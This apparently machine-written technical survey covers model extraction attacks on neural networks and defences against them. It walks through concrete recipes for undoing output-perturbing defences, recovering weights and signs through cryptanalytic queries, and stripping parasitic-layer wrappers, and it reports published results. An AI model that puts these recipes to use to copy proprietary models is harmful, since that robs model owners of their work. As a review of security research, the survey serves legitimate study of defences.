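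A wrapper can make an answer look very different from the truth without hiding the truth. For example, a wrapper could take the tenth root of every probability and rescale the results to add up to 1. This turns (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) into about (0.40, 0.31, 0.29) and always preserves the order. An attacker can undo it by raising the returned numbers to the tenth power and rescaling them, which gives (0.89, 0.07, 0.04) even from these two-decimal figures. APGP's objective would reward this wrapper because it counts only distance from the true answer. It does not require different true answers to lead to the same returned answer, as they do under reverse sigmoid.

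*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to compute the inverse, so the attacker does not have to work it out by hand. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reimplements this attack for an attacker who knows the defence and can run it herself.

1. Train 20 small models of her own on public data. She can see their true probabilities.
2. Run the defence on those probabilities, which gives a million pairs of altered and true answers.
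3. Train a three-layer network to turn the altered answers back into the true ones.
4. Query the protected service, pass its answers through this network, and train the copy on the results.

The original attack can also detect which defence a service uses. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* proposes another framework for getting past defences that alter the outputs.

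Tang and colleagues add their own attack, the Bayes attack, which replaces the trained network with a lookup table. The attacker lists possible true answers, applies the defence to each, and keeps those that produce the answer she received. She then guesses their average, which minimises the expected squared error if the table reflects how often each answer occurs. In the reverse-sigmoid example, the four candidates average about (0.89, 0.05, 0.05) if they are equally likely. She still can't tell whether lynx or dog comes second, but she has recovered the confidence in cat almost exactly.

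No table can contain every possible answer, so the version Tang and colleagues tested samples 20 candidates around each of the 50,000 true answers. A real attacker does not have those answers. They point out that the attacker isn't told which true answer belongs to which image, and that they spread the candidates out widely. The attack still has information it would lack in practice, so its results are better read as a stress test of the defence than as a prediction of how well a real attack would do.

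The table shows the accuracy of the attacker's copy in their tests of reverse sigmoid, with β and γ set so that no answer changed by much more than 1.0 in total, out of a possible 2. The attacker sent 50,000 images of other kinds, taken from ImageNet or a smaller version of it. Her copy had the same architecture as the base model.

| Dataset | No defence | Reverse sigmoid, taken at face value | Labels only | D-DAE | Partial Bayes attack |
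|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 83.00% | 76.92% | 72.47% | 80.76% | 82.81% |
| CUB-200 | 71.28% | 57.71% | 49.10% | 61.41% | 71.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96% | 62.80% | 55.54% | 63.61% | 65.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.32% | 84.86% | 83.51% | 85.62% | 86.58% |

The trained inverse recovered between a quarter and a third of the lost accuracy on three of the datasets, and nearly two-thirds on Caltech-256. The lookup table recovered almost all of it, except on CIFAR-10, where the loss was small and the table recovered about 70% of it.

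Copies trained on labels alone were less accurate here than copies trained on the altered probabilities, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. They had chosen the mildest settings that cut the copy's accuracy by at least 20%, whereas the limit of 1.0 was set without regard to the copy's accuracy and left a lot of useful information in the probabilities. An attacker with some correctly labelled images can train a copy each way, test both and keep the better one.

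A defence that looks strong against an unsuspecting attacker may be easier to undo. ModelGuard-W, the first of Tang and colleagues' two defences, uses optimisation to choose each answer within the same limit of 1.0. On Caltech-256, it held the copy to 56.02% when the attacker used the probabilities as given. Using only the labels raised this to 72.47%, and the lookup table raised it to 80.83%. D-DAE lowered it to 50.97%, so a badly fitting inverse can leave the attacker worse off.

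The second defence, ModelGuard-S, is designed to destroy information. For each top label, the service keeps a list of representative answers. When a new true answer arrives, the service returns the first representative within the permitted distance. If there is none, it returns the true answer and adds it to the list. The service therefore returns the same answer for many different true answers, and an attacker can at best guess the average of the group.

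Taking the first suitable representative rather than the nearest ensures that a repeated query always gets the same response. If the service chose the nearest, a later addition to the list could change the response, and the attacker would learn that the true answer lies about midway between the two representatives. On Caltech-256, none of the attacks raised the copy's accuracy above 75.17%, compared with 71.72% when the attacker used the responses unaltered.

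### What a wrapper that keeps the labels can hide

If a wrapper keeps the top label exactly, the attacker can always train on that label, however the wrapper changes the probabilities. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) raises this objection to label-preserving defences in general. The wrapper can still hide the base model's confidence and which other classes the model treats as similar to the top one, so it can at most remove the advantage that this information gives over labels alone.

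In the table, that advantage is about 22 percentage points on CUB-200, which covers 200 species of bird. Many of these species look alike, so the probabilities of the runners-up probably teach a copy a lot. The advantage is about 10 points on Caltech-256 and CIFAR-100, and less than 4 on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues attribute the small differences on CIFAR-10 to its having only ten classes, which makes labels nearly enough for copying. They conclude that no defence can be effective there without changing some labels.

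The defence is somewhat weaker than even these figures suggest. In another test, the service returned only labels, and the attacker submitted three randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image and averaged the responses. On Caltech-256, the copy's accuracy rose from 72.47% to 75.81%. When versions of an image receive different labels, averaging them produces a mixed label, which probably restores some of the hidden uncertainty.

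Honest users lose the same information as the attacker, because the service sends both the same answers. Some users rely on confidence to spot images unlike the training data, for which the model should have lower confidence. Tang and colleagues score how well this works on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With ModelGuard-S, the score stayed at 0.8 or above as long as the limit on changes was 0.75 or less. When the service returned only labels, the score was 0.5. A customer who needs only labels loses nothing from such a wrapper, but the owner could serve that customer equally well by not returning probabilities at all.

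Adaptive misinformation hinders copying from labels by returning wrong answers for images that look unlike the training data, which an attacker without suitable images has to send. On CUB-200, it lowered the base model's accuracy from 82.19% to 81.22%, and that of a copy trained on its labels from 49.10% to 27.27%. But the service also returned probabilities, and the partial Bayes attack used them to reach 71.61%, about the same as with no defence.

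## What a faithful wrapper still gives to an attacker who trains a copy

Wrappers placed before or inside the base model change some labels, unlike an output wrapper that keeps the top label. But if they change only a few, a simple calculation shows that this helps the owner little.

### Adding up the disagreements

Suppose the wrapped model and the base model give different labels on a share d of inputs, and the attacker's copy and the wrapped model give different labels on a share e. On every other input, all three models give the same label. So

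disagreement between copy and base model ≤ d + e.

If d = 1% and e = 2%, then out of 100 images, the wrapper changes one label and the copy disagrees with the wrapped model on two. The copy therefore matches the base model on at least 97 images, and on 99 if one of its two errors restores the changed image's original label. Its accuracy is at most three percentage points below the base model's.

An owner can also use the bound to work out what e must be for a given level of protection. If she changes 1% of the answers and wants every copy to differ from the base model on at least 20% of inputs, e has to be at least 19%, so almost all of the protection would have to come from the wrapped model being hard to imitate.

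Both shares must be measured over the same inputs, and the bound doesn't show how many queries the attacker needs to bring e down to 2%. The owner could therefore use a wrapper that makes the function harder to learn, which raises e without raising d, or one that changes answers only on inputs that honest users don't send. The owner could also accept that attackers can copy the behaviour and try to protect only the weights.

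### Copying from answers that contain errors

If an attacker wants to copy the base model, the labels that a wrapper changes are errors in her training data. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) measures how much random errors harm copies of graph neural networks. These models label the nodes of a network, such as a shop's products, linked when people buy them together.

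The attacker has plenty of unlabelled nodes but can ask for only 100 labels, and the service returns no probabilities. She first passes her nodes through a network with random weights, which turns each node into a list of numbers and uses no queries. She groups the lists into 100 clusters, queries the node nearest the centre of each, and trains a small classifier on the answers. As a defence, the service changes each label with 10% probability.

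| Dataset | Accuracy of the target | Accuracy of the copy | Accuracy of the copy with 10% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| CS | 93.9% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| Photo | 93.0% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| Reddit | 94.8% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 65.5% | 62.7% |

The copy lost between 0.5 and 4.3 points. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of up to 2.1 points, so the smallest losses may be due to chance.

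Honest users would lose more than the attacker. If the service replaced a tenth of its correct labels with wrong ones, its accuracy on Physics would fall from 96.0% to about 86%. The copy reached 90.0%, so it would be more accurate than the service it learned from. Random errors have no pattern for a copy to learn, and the correct labels around them largely outweigh them.

Errors do more harm when there are few labels. With only ten queries on Pubmed, a network of scientific papers, the copy's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.2%. The standard deviations are 6 and 7 points, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

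A near-identity wrapper would usually change far fewer than 10% of the labels, and not at random. A fixed wrapper makes the same changes every time, probably mostly near the boundaries between classes. If the copy learns this pattern, e is small and the copy differs from the base model on about a fraction d of inputs. If it smooths over the changes instead, it can end up closer to the base model than the wrapped model is. The owner gains little either way. A wrapper with d = 1% would change only two or three of the 250 labels that Jagielski and colleagues needed for a fairly accurate copy on CIFAR10.

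### Could a wrapper make the function harder to learn?

An attacker who trains a copy never looks for corners, so she has no need to sort the real ones from the decoys.

No known published experiment trains copies of the same model with and without a near-identity wrapper and compares the results, so there is no evidence that parasitic layers raise e.

There is also reason to think e can't rise very far if the attacker has enough queries and computing power. Suppose she searches a large collection of networks that includes the base model, and picks the one that best matches the wrapped model. The base model disagrees with the wrapped model on a share d of inputs, so the best match disagrees with it on at most d. Her copy then disagrees with the base model on at most 2d, which is 2% if d is 1%.

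Nobody can do such a search for a large network, and ordinary training only approximates it. A wrapper might therefore make copying slower or more expensive, perhaps by putting its errors where they interfere with training the most, but it can't make the behaviour unlearnable in principle.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) supports this with a theorem about binary classifiers. The theorem treats any defence as a random procedure that sometimes returns the wrong label, and it assumes that the attacker can make up her own inputs. Under these conditions, the defence increases the number of queries she needs by only a logarithmic factor. Majority voting helps show why so few extra queries can be enough. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of five answers to the same query is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and the majority of 15 about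 0.003% of the time.

Voting on a repeated query doesn't work against a fixed wrapper, but for some functions the attacker can vary the input instead. *Lecture 19* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), notes from an MIT course, describes a model that holds a secret list of n bits, s. The input a is also a list of n bits. The model counts the positions where both lists have a 1 and returns 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd, except that it sometimes returns the wrong bit. The fastest known algorithm for recovering s from random examples takes time that grows almost exponentially with n.

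An attacker who chooses the inputs can recover s quickly. To find the first bit of s, she queries a random a, then changes its first bit and queries again. If s = (1, 0, 1) and a = (0, 1, 1), the correct answers are 1 and 0, which differ because the first bit of s is 1. With 10% errors, both answers are correct at least 80% of the time, so she repeats the test with new random inputs and takes a majority vote. Because she uses new inputs each time, this works even if a repeated input always gets the same error, provided that errors affect only a small share of all inputs.

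The example shows that errors can stop an attacker who learns from random examples without stopping one who chooses her queries. Trained networks are not the kind of function in the example, so it proves nothing about them directly.

Some networks are hard to copy. Ozer and Yun note that a specially designed ReLU network with few layers can compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient attacker can distinguish from random ones. But a model that its owner trained on examples is evidently learnable from examples. A wrapper could contain its own pseudorandom function, but this would make only the answers it changes unpredictable, and those are a share d of the total.

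An owner can also limit the number of queries. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models that answer only authorised queries, includes a proof that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power. It also gives a limit on the number N of authorised answers:

N < c·(k + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where k measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error of the copies that the owner wants to prevent, δ is a probability of failure and c is a constant. Preventing copies with an error of 10% requires a limit about 100 times lower than preventing only those with an error of 1%.

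The owner of a particular network can't use this formula to choose a number, because c and k are generally unknown. Zhao and colleagues likewise consider current theory insufficient to quantify the fundamental limits of extraction. The formula also assumes independent random queries, and queries the attacker chooses can reveal much more. Ozer and Yun give the example of two classes separated by a straight line through the centre of a circle. An attacker needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to locate the line to within a thousandth of its possible range, but only about ten queries if each one halves the remaining range.

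### Changing answers that honest users don't see

Random errors did little to stop the attack on graph networks. *Model Privacy* (2025), a theoretical framework for weighing usefulness against resistance to copying, stresses that effective changes to the answers need a structure that depends on the queries. Adaptive misinformation has such a structure because it gives wrong answers for unfamiliar images. It keeps d small for honest users while giving some attackers a badly labelled training set.

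How well this defence works depends on the attacker's data. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish attackers who have data from the same distribution as the training set, data from the same field but a different distribution, unrelated data, or no real data. The defence can mislead attackers who send unrelated or artificial images. An attacker whose images resemble those of honest users gets the same faithful answers, and the d + e bound applies to her in full. The service would also deliberately give wrong answers to honest users who sometimes send unusual images.

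Parasitic layers are not designed to tell attackers from users. The LeNet wrappers changed many answers for inputs just across a class boundary, so attackers who concentrate their queries there might collect more wrong labels, but those who send ordinary images would not.

The owner could instead monitor each customer's queries and cut off anyone who seems to be extracting the model. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines whether such monitoring can be proven secure. A defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they succeed. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of simple questions. For models that a decision tree of reasonable size can compute, the paper proves that no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also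 be sound.

The proof assumes that the problem with the secret bits stays hard for an attacker who has only random examples, even if she has a great deal of computing power. It builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which showed how to learn decision trees from queries while an observer who sees every query and answer learns nothing. An attacker can use the same idea to hide her purpose from the service.

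This rules out a general proof of security for such monitoring, but a particular monitor may still catch current attacks. The theorem also doesn't directly cover image classifiers, or wrappers that return wrong answers instead of cutting customers off. But a wrapper that returns wrong answers also has to recognise suspicious queries, and it has less information for doing so if it sees only one input at a time.

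### What even perfect obfuscation would reveal

A defender can still try to protect the weights while letting the behaviour be copied. Cryptographers have studied a much stronger version of this idea. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first version 2001) defines an obfuscator as a method of rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but becomes unintelligible. In the ideal case, called a virtual black box, an attacker can efficiently compute from the rewritten program only what she could also compute by sending it queries.

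Even this ideal would not protect a function that attackers can learn from queries. Barak and colleagues point out that obfuscation is trivial for such functions, because the owner can run the learning algorithm herself and publish the result. The attacker's copy of the toy network from the earlier sections,

6·ReLU(x1 − 0.5x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 + x2),

is a perfect obfuscation of the original in this sense. It conceals that P's weights were (2, −1) and not (1, −0.5), and this makes no difference to anyone. Hiding weights is worthwhile only if queries leave the attacker with an approximate copy and exact recovery fails.

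An owner who gives out the model file faces a further difficulty. Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can make every program reveal only what queries to it would reveal. The proof starts with a program C that returns a secret β for another secret, α, and zero for any other input. A second program, D, checks whether any program it is given returns β for α. Anyone who holds both programs, however scrambled, can run D on C and get a positive result. Someone who can only send queries has to guess a secret first, and if the secrets have 128 bits, each guess has about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. The full proof combines the two programs into one and, for programs written as circuits, assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

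Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and it doesn't show that an ordinary image classifier is impossible to obfuscate. But using a simple architecture doesn't avoid the theorem. Under common assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, the theorem also holds for circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which resemble shallow networks of on-off neurons.

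Barak and colleagues also consider obfuscators that preserve the function only approximately, which is closer to what a near-identity wrapper does. Their impossibility result still holds if, for every input, the obfuscator's random choices are very likely to produce a program that is correct on that input. A wrapper usually guarantees less, because each retraining with new noise may change the labels of the same borderline images, even if 99% of ordinary images keep theirs. Barak and colleagues left open whether obfuscation is possible when the program only has to be right on most inputs, so their theorem doesn't rule out hiding weights with such a wrapper.

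## Recovering the weights of a wrapped network

Neither the obfuscation theorem nor any published experiment settles whether a fixed wrapper can hide the base model's weights. A base model and its wrapper together form a larger ReLU network, so an attacker can treat the decoys as extra neurons and try to recover them along with the real ones. If she succeeds, she has a working copy of the wrapped model, even if she doesn't know it contains a wrapper. The wrapper therefore helps the owner only if the larger network is too hard to recover, or if the recovered weights differ from the base model's.

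### The two-neuron network behind a wrapper

The toy network shows how the weights can come out wrong. With the wrapper g(x1, x2) = (x1 + 0.1·ReLU(x1 − x2), x2) in front, it computes

3·ReLU(2x1 − x2 + 0.2D − 1) − ReLU(x1 + x2 + 0.1D), where D = ReLU(x1 − x2).

Suppose the service accepts only inputs between 0 and 1. As the earlier example showed, the attacker then finds the decoy, where the slope changes by (−0.1, 0.1). The attacker also gets the wrong weight ratio for P, because the slope changes by (6.6, −3.6) at a point on P's boundary, which gives a ratio of about −0.55 instead of −0.5.

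The two boundaries are straight inside the unit square and meet only at its corner, (1, 1). Nothing she can observe there places one neuron before the other, so she can put both in the same layer:

h(x) = ReLU(6.6x1 − 3.6x2 − 3) − 0.1·ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 − x2.

This copy matches the wrapped model everywhere in the square, where Q is always active and so needs no ReLU. The two differ outside the square. At (3, 4), for example, the wrapped model returns −4 and the copy returns −4.6. The attacker can therefore reproduce the wrapped model's output on every valid input, but has not recovered P's weights.

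If she is allowed to send any input, she can also recover the weights. Along the line x2 = 3, she reaches P's boundary at x1 = 2, before the decoy's at x1 = 3. The decoy is off at (2, 3), so the slope changes by (6, −3), which has the correct ratio. She can then also find P's weight on the decoy, D. Let a, b and c be P's weights on x1, x2 and D, all multiplied by the same unknown factor. The point in the square gives a + c = 6.6 and b − c = −3.6, which many values satisfy. The point (2, 3) gives a = 6 and b = −3, so c = 0.6. These are the true weights 2, −1 and 0.2, multiplied by 3.

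Rejecting invalid inputs therefore protects P's weights in this example, but only because P's boundary doesn't cross the decoy inside the square. If P's bias were −0.5 instead of −1, the two would cross at (0.5, 0.5), and the attacker could measure P on both sides of the decoy with valid inputs. The noise in a parasitic layer's training is supposed to make decoys cross real boundaries near the data, but those crossings let an attacker separate the two.

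### Signs without an exponential search

In 2020, a wrapper might have stopped the attack at the sign step. On a 16 × 16 grid, each of the first three layers of a parasitic wrapper has 512 units, and the first receives only 256 values. An attacker who treated these units as ordinary neurons would have had to test 2⁵¹² combinations of signs.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a test of one neuron at a time, called the neuron wiggle. At one of the neuron's critical points, the attacker shifts the layer's input slightly in the direction of the recovered weights, then by the same amount in the opposite direction. Shifts along this line change the neuron's pre-activation as much as possible for their size. ReLU blocks the neuron's contribution on the side where it is off, so the output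 should change more on the side where it is on.

We can try this for P at (2, 3), where the recovered weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.5. Moving to (2.01, 2.995) changes the output by 0.07, and moving to (1.99, 3.005) changes it by only 0.005, so P is on in the first direction. In a large network, other neurons can hide this difference, so the attacker repeats the test at many critical points and uses the majority result.

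This recovered all but ten of the signs on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 1.2 million parameters). But the experiment started from weights that were already correct up to sign, and obtaining those weights turned out to be harder than recovering the signs.

### Reaching deeper layers

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) combined the 2020 method for weights with the newer one for signs. Recovering the weights now took most of the time. On MNIST models, refining them took up to 33 times as long as finding them, but Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker can skip the refinement or do it in parallel with the rest of the attack. Even so, the attack didn't get past the third layer of a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. After 36 hours, it had recovered only six of the 16 neurons in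 the fourth layer, even with perfect knowledge of the first three.

One of the two reasons Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) identified in *Navigating the Deep* is that an earlier layer can restrict what a later one receives. If only two neurons are on in one layer and three in the next, those three values can vary in only two independent ways, and many sets of weights fit the measurements. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of the critical points gave a unique answer. The researchers could use at least 90% of the points by looking for weights that fit pairs of them at once.

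The other reason is that the attack can mistake a deeper neuron for one in the layer it is recovering. This happens when the same neurons in the layers between are active at two of the deeper neuron's critical points, because the rows of weights from those two points then match. It is mostly a problem in narrow networks. In the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer, only three of the 189 groups of matching rows came from another layer.

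With these repairs, the attack recovered an MNIST-trained network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each from start to finish in under two hours, using about 300 million queries. The copy's relative error was at most about 0.00003 on 75% of the inputs in the test region, where each input value could be as large as 1,000. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered only 12 neurons, and those imprecisely.

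The attack still requires everything that the 2020 attack did, including a known architecture and unprocessed outputs.

### Convolutional networks

LeNet and other image models also contain pooling layers, and max pooling hides many corners. It passes on only the largest value in each small patch, so an attacker can't see a neuron switch on or off while a neighbour has a larger value. But pooling also creates new corners where two neurons tie for the largest value. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) uses both kinds of corner. At a tie, two patches of the layer's input give the same result when multiplied by the filter, which gives an equation for the filter's weights.

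This attack still needs the unprocessed outputs. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked the same network, LeNet-5, using only its labels. They also dropped the step of sorting critical points by neuron. All the neurons in one channel of a convolutional layer share a filter, so points from different positions can help recover the same weights. The attack recovered both convolutional layers in about 13 hours, with every weight accurate to within about 10⁻¹¹.

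### Attacks that see only labels

Without numerical outputs, the attacker can't measure slopes directly, but she can trace the boundary between two classes. This boundary is flat until it meets a critical hyperplane, where it generally bends. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues follow the boundary, record the bends and compute the weights from them. They report recovering a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10.

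According to Chen, Tang and colleagues, that experiment relied on inside access to the network to find the bends, group them and compute the weights. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time needed to group the points, which would have taken weeks with a simple implementation. The newer method makes the grouping much faster. In a smaller network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, it recovered the first two layers and 26 neurons of the third using labels alone.

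| Attack | Attacker sees | What it recovered | Queries (approx.) | Time (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | outputs | eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | 300 million | 1.8 hours |
| *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* | outputs | both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 160 million | 42 hours |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | labels | both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | 13 hours |
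| Chen, Tang and colleagues | labels | first two hidden layers of 64 neurons | 1.8 billion | 4.3 hours |

The times come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide to which method is faster. Query counts matter more when a service charges for queries or limits them, and billions of queries would be easy to notice.

Depth can raise the count much further. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained networks with 20 layers and found neurons that were almost always on. The probability of seeing the rarest switches fell exponentially with depth. An attacker who never sees a neuron switch can't find its boundary, and leaving the neuron out makes her weights for the next layer wrong. Collecting more points reduces the error only up to a limit.

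A wrapper can easily contain always-on neurons, as the earlier example ReLU(x + 10) − 10 did. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues consider them no obstacle to an attacker who sees the outputs, because on the inputs of interest they compute a fixed linear function that the last layer can absorb. For attackers who see only labels, Ito and colleagues propose recovering the neurons' effect from boundaries in the next layer. The resulting copy is correct as long as the neurons stay on. Always-on neurons are therefore an obstacle to the 2024 attack but not necessarily to its successors.

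### When the attacker doesn't know the architecture

Nearly all of these attacks require the attacker to know the layers in advance, which gives an owner a reason to keep the wrapper secret. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* removes this requirement for fully connected networks whose outputs are visible. The attacker guesses a layer's width, starting at one, and runs part of the attack for each guess. If she guesses 12 for a layer with 10 neurons, the rows she recovers for the next layer end in two zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. Another test shows when she has reached the last hidden layer.

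For convolutional networks, Liu, Ma and colleagues infer the architecture from the positions of the nonzero weights. A neuron with a 5 × 5 filter responds to only 25 positions in each input channel, while a fully connected neuron responds to every position. Similar clues reveal the stride, padding and pooling. The method identified the architecture of every model in their tests, using either outputs or labels and few extra queries.

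A wrapper that covers a whole layer looks like a few more convolutional layers, so these methods might find it. But they rely on each layer being of one type. A wrapper on 256 of a layer's outputs passes those values through convolutions and leaves the rest unchanged, and none of the published methods seems designed for that.

### How much work the wrapper adds

The decoys are less of an obstacle than their number suggests. The common version of LeNet has 6,508 ReLU units, and a wrapper on 256 outputs adds 1,792. If the number of critical points the attacker needs grows like N·log N, where N is the number of ReLU units, as in the 2020 attack, she needs about 31% more of them, and comparing every pair takes about 72% more work. A wrapper on all 4,704 outputs of the first layer adds about 33,000 units and multiplies the number of points by seven.

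These estimates treat every unit as a separate neuron, but a wrapper has only 300 weights, and all the units in a channel share the same ones. They also share a sign, so a wrapper layer with two channels has four combinations of signs to test instead of 2⁵¹². Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered two convolutional layers from labels, with 6,304 units between them, more than three times as many as the smaller wrapper has.

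The owner can disguise the convolution by choosing the 256 outputs at random, so that neighbours in the wrapper's square are not neighbours in the base model. But each unit in the wrapper's first layer still depends on at most 25 of the outputs, so an attacker could probably reconstruct the square by checking which outputs occur together in the recovered rows.

Depth looks like a more serious obstacle. LeNet has four hidden layers, and one wrapper brings the total to eight. The published attack that recovered eight layers from start to finish did so on layers of eight neurons, while the wrapper's layers have hundreds. (Attacks on convolutional networks may go deeper than this suggests. Liu, Ma and colleagues mention one that recovered deeper networks of the VGG type, layer by layer.)

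The wrapper's width also brings back the problem of layers that restrict one another, since 256 values can't move 512 units independently. The convolution again helps the attacker, because a unit in the wrapper's second layer receives only 50 values, which depend on a 9 × 9 patch of 81 wrapped outputs. If most of those outputs are positive, she can vary them in enough ways to determine the 50 weights, but if many are zero, she has to combine several points.

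A partial wrapper has a more basic weakness, because much of the base model's computation bypasses it. Suppose the wrapper covers 256 outputs of LeNet's first layer, all near the top of one of the six grids. The second layer applies the same filters everywhere, including at the bottom of the grids, which the wrapper doesn't affect. An attacker can recover the filters from there as if there were no wrapper.

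This doesn't work if the wrapper comes after the second convolution, because each neuron in the next fully connected layer receives some wrapped values. But its weights on the unwrapped values keep their correct ratios. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe the original attack as grouping two rows of weights when enough of their entries agree, so the unwrapped entries alone might be enough to match them. Wrapping the whole layer closes both gaps, which is a better reason to do it than the number of adversarial examples it undoes.

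That leaves numerical error, which Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues name as the main limit on their complete attack. Errors grow from layer to layer, so four extra layers make them worse. The decoys of a near-identity wrapper can also be hard to measure. In the toy network, the slope along x1 changes by only 0.1 at the decoy inside the square and by 6.6 at P's boundary, so the same small error in the slopes misplaces the decoy's corner about 66 times as far. An attacker who wants the base model's weights can't leave the decoy out, because it shifts P's weight ratio by 9%.

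Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues deal with such corners by using only points where the slope changes a lot to refine the weights. This can work for decoys too, since the size of the change depends on which later neurons are on. At (3, 3), where P is on, the slope along x1 changes by 0.5 at the decoy, five times as much as inside the square.

Decoys that lie close together force the attacker to take short steps. With 64-bit outputs this hardly matters, because steps of 0.0001 still give slopes accurate to about 10⁻¹². If the service rounds its outputs to four decimals, a step of 0.001 can give a slope error of 0.1, as large as the decoy's whole effect. Wu, Liu and colleagues report that an adaptive attack has overcome rounding on unwrapped networks by taking longer steps. Closely spaced decoys would interfere with those longer steps, so a wrapper combined with rounding might resist this attack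 better than either alone. Rounding would not affect an attacker who works from labels.

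## Finding and removing the wrapper once its weights are known

An attacker who has the wrapped model's weights, either from a file on a device or from a successful extraction, already has a working model. She may still want to remove the wrapper because the base model runs faster without it. If the owner put a different wrapper on each customer's device, removing one would also give her the base model that all the devices share.

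Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, measured how much the common model helps an attacker. They gave each device its own altered version of one network, using a method other than parasitic layers. Adversarial examples made with the unaltered network fooled the devices about 80% of the time, compared with only about 46% for examples made on one device and tried on the others.

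### Replacing a block with the identity

The obvious way to look for a wrapper is to replace a suspected block of layers with the identity, so that the block's inputs pass straight to the next layer, and count how many predicted labels change. The attacker needs some ordinary images for this but not their correct labels, because she compares the shortened model's predictions with the wrapped model's.

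The attacker has few blocks to try. LeNet with one wrapper has nine layers with weights, five of its own and four from the wrapper, which makes 45 runs of consecutive layers. Most of these runs output a different number of values than they take in, so they can't be wrappers. In a model file, the wrapper is also recognizable by its shape, since four convolutions in a row with only one or two channels each are unusual in the middle of a classifier.

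Removing parasitic layers restores the base model exactly. The owner inserts them without changing any other weights, so in the wrapped model f2(w(f1(x))), f1 and f2 are still the base model's own layers. Deleting w leaves f2(f1(x)). It doesn't matter how much w distorted the values, because the attacker never has to reverse the distortion. (This follows from the way the owner builds the model. It is not an experimental result.)

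In the toy network with the two-input wrapper in front, this brings the output at (1, 0) back from 2.5 to 2 and restores P's true weights.

The attacker could also replace the block with a linear map that she fits to its inputs and outputs. This sounds more careful, but it can give a worse result. If she fits the toy wrapper by least squares on inputs spread evenly over the unit square, its first output becomes

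1.05x1 − 0.05x2 + 0.017.

P then receives about 2.1x1 − 1.1x2 − 0.967, which has a weight ratio of −0.52 instead of −0.5. The fitted map approximates the wrapper better than the identity does, but only the identity recovers the base model. So the attacker should treat a good fit as a sign that the block is a wrapper, then round the fitted map to the identity.

Fitting is more useful to an attacker who calculated the weights from queries. Her copy has the neurons of each layer in an arbitrary order and on arbitrary scales, so deleting the block would send values to the wrong neurons. She can tell from the fitted map which output copies which input, because each output depends mainly on one input. The scale is harder to determine. If an output is about 3.15 times its input, her copy may have scaled it by 3 while the wrapper added 5%, or scaled it by 3.15 while the wrapper added nothing. She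 can narrow down the possibilities because the wrapper uses the same filters at every position, but some of the base model's weights may still be wrong by a few percent.

The test can also wrongly identify part of the base model as the wrapper. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its own input. If the correction is small, removing the block changes few labels, so an attacker may delete a real layer.

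### Additions that leave the output exactly unchanged

Several other defences add parts that have no effect on the output. These parts can hinder an attacker who has the model file or can measure the device, but not one who works only from queries.

*MimosaNet*, for example, adds deceptive neurons to make a network fragile, so that a thief can't disguise a stolen copy by altering its weights slightly. In the simplest version, two neurons have the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so their contributions cancel. In a test on MNIST, noise of less than 1% of the weights' size reduced the modified network's accuracy from 98.4% to about 10%.

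The method also splits real neurons into several parts to make the fake neurons harder to pick out. The fake and real neurons in a group share a bias, which makes the groups easy to find, so the defence relies on the number of combinations an attacker would have to try within a group. One of the test networks had 44 neurons in each hidden layer, which form only 946 pairs but about two trillion sets of 22. If the neurons that cancel always switch on together and have proportional outputs, an attacker can look for those properties directly instead of trying combinations.

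*MimosaNet* also tests block replacement, in which a newly trained network replaces the hidden layers. The best accuracy was 71% with nine added neurons and at most 17% with 18 or more. The paper reports no figure for the original network without added neurons, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the deceptive neurons and how much to the training.

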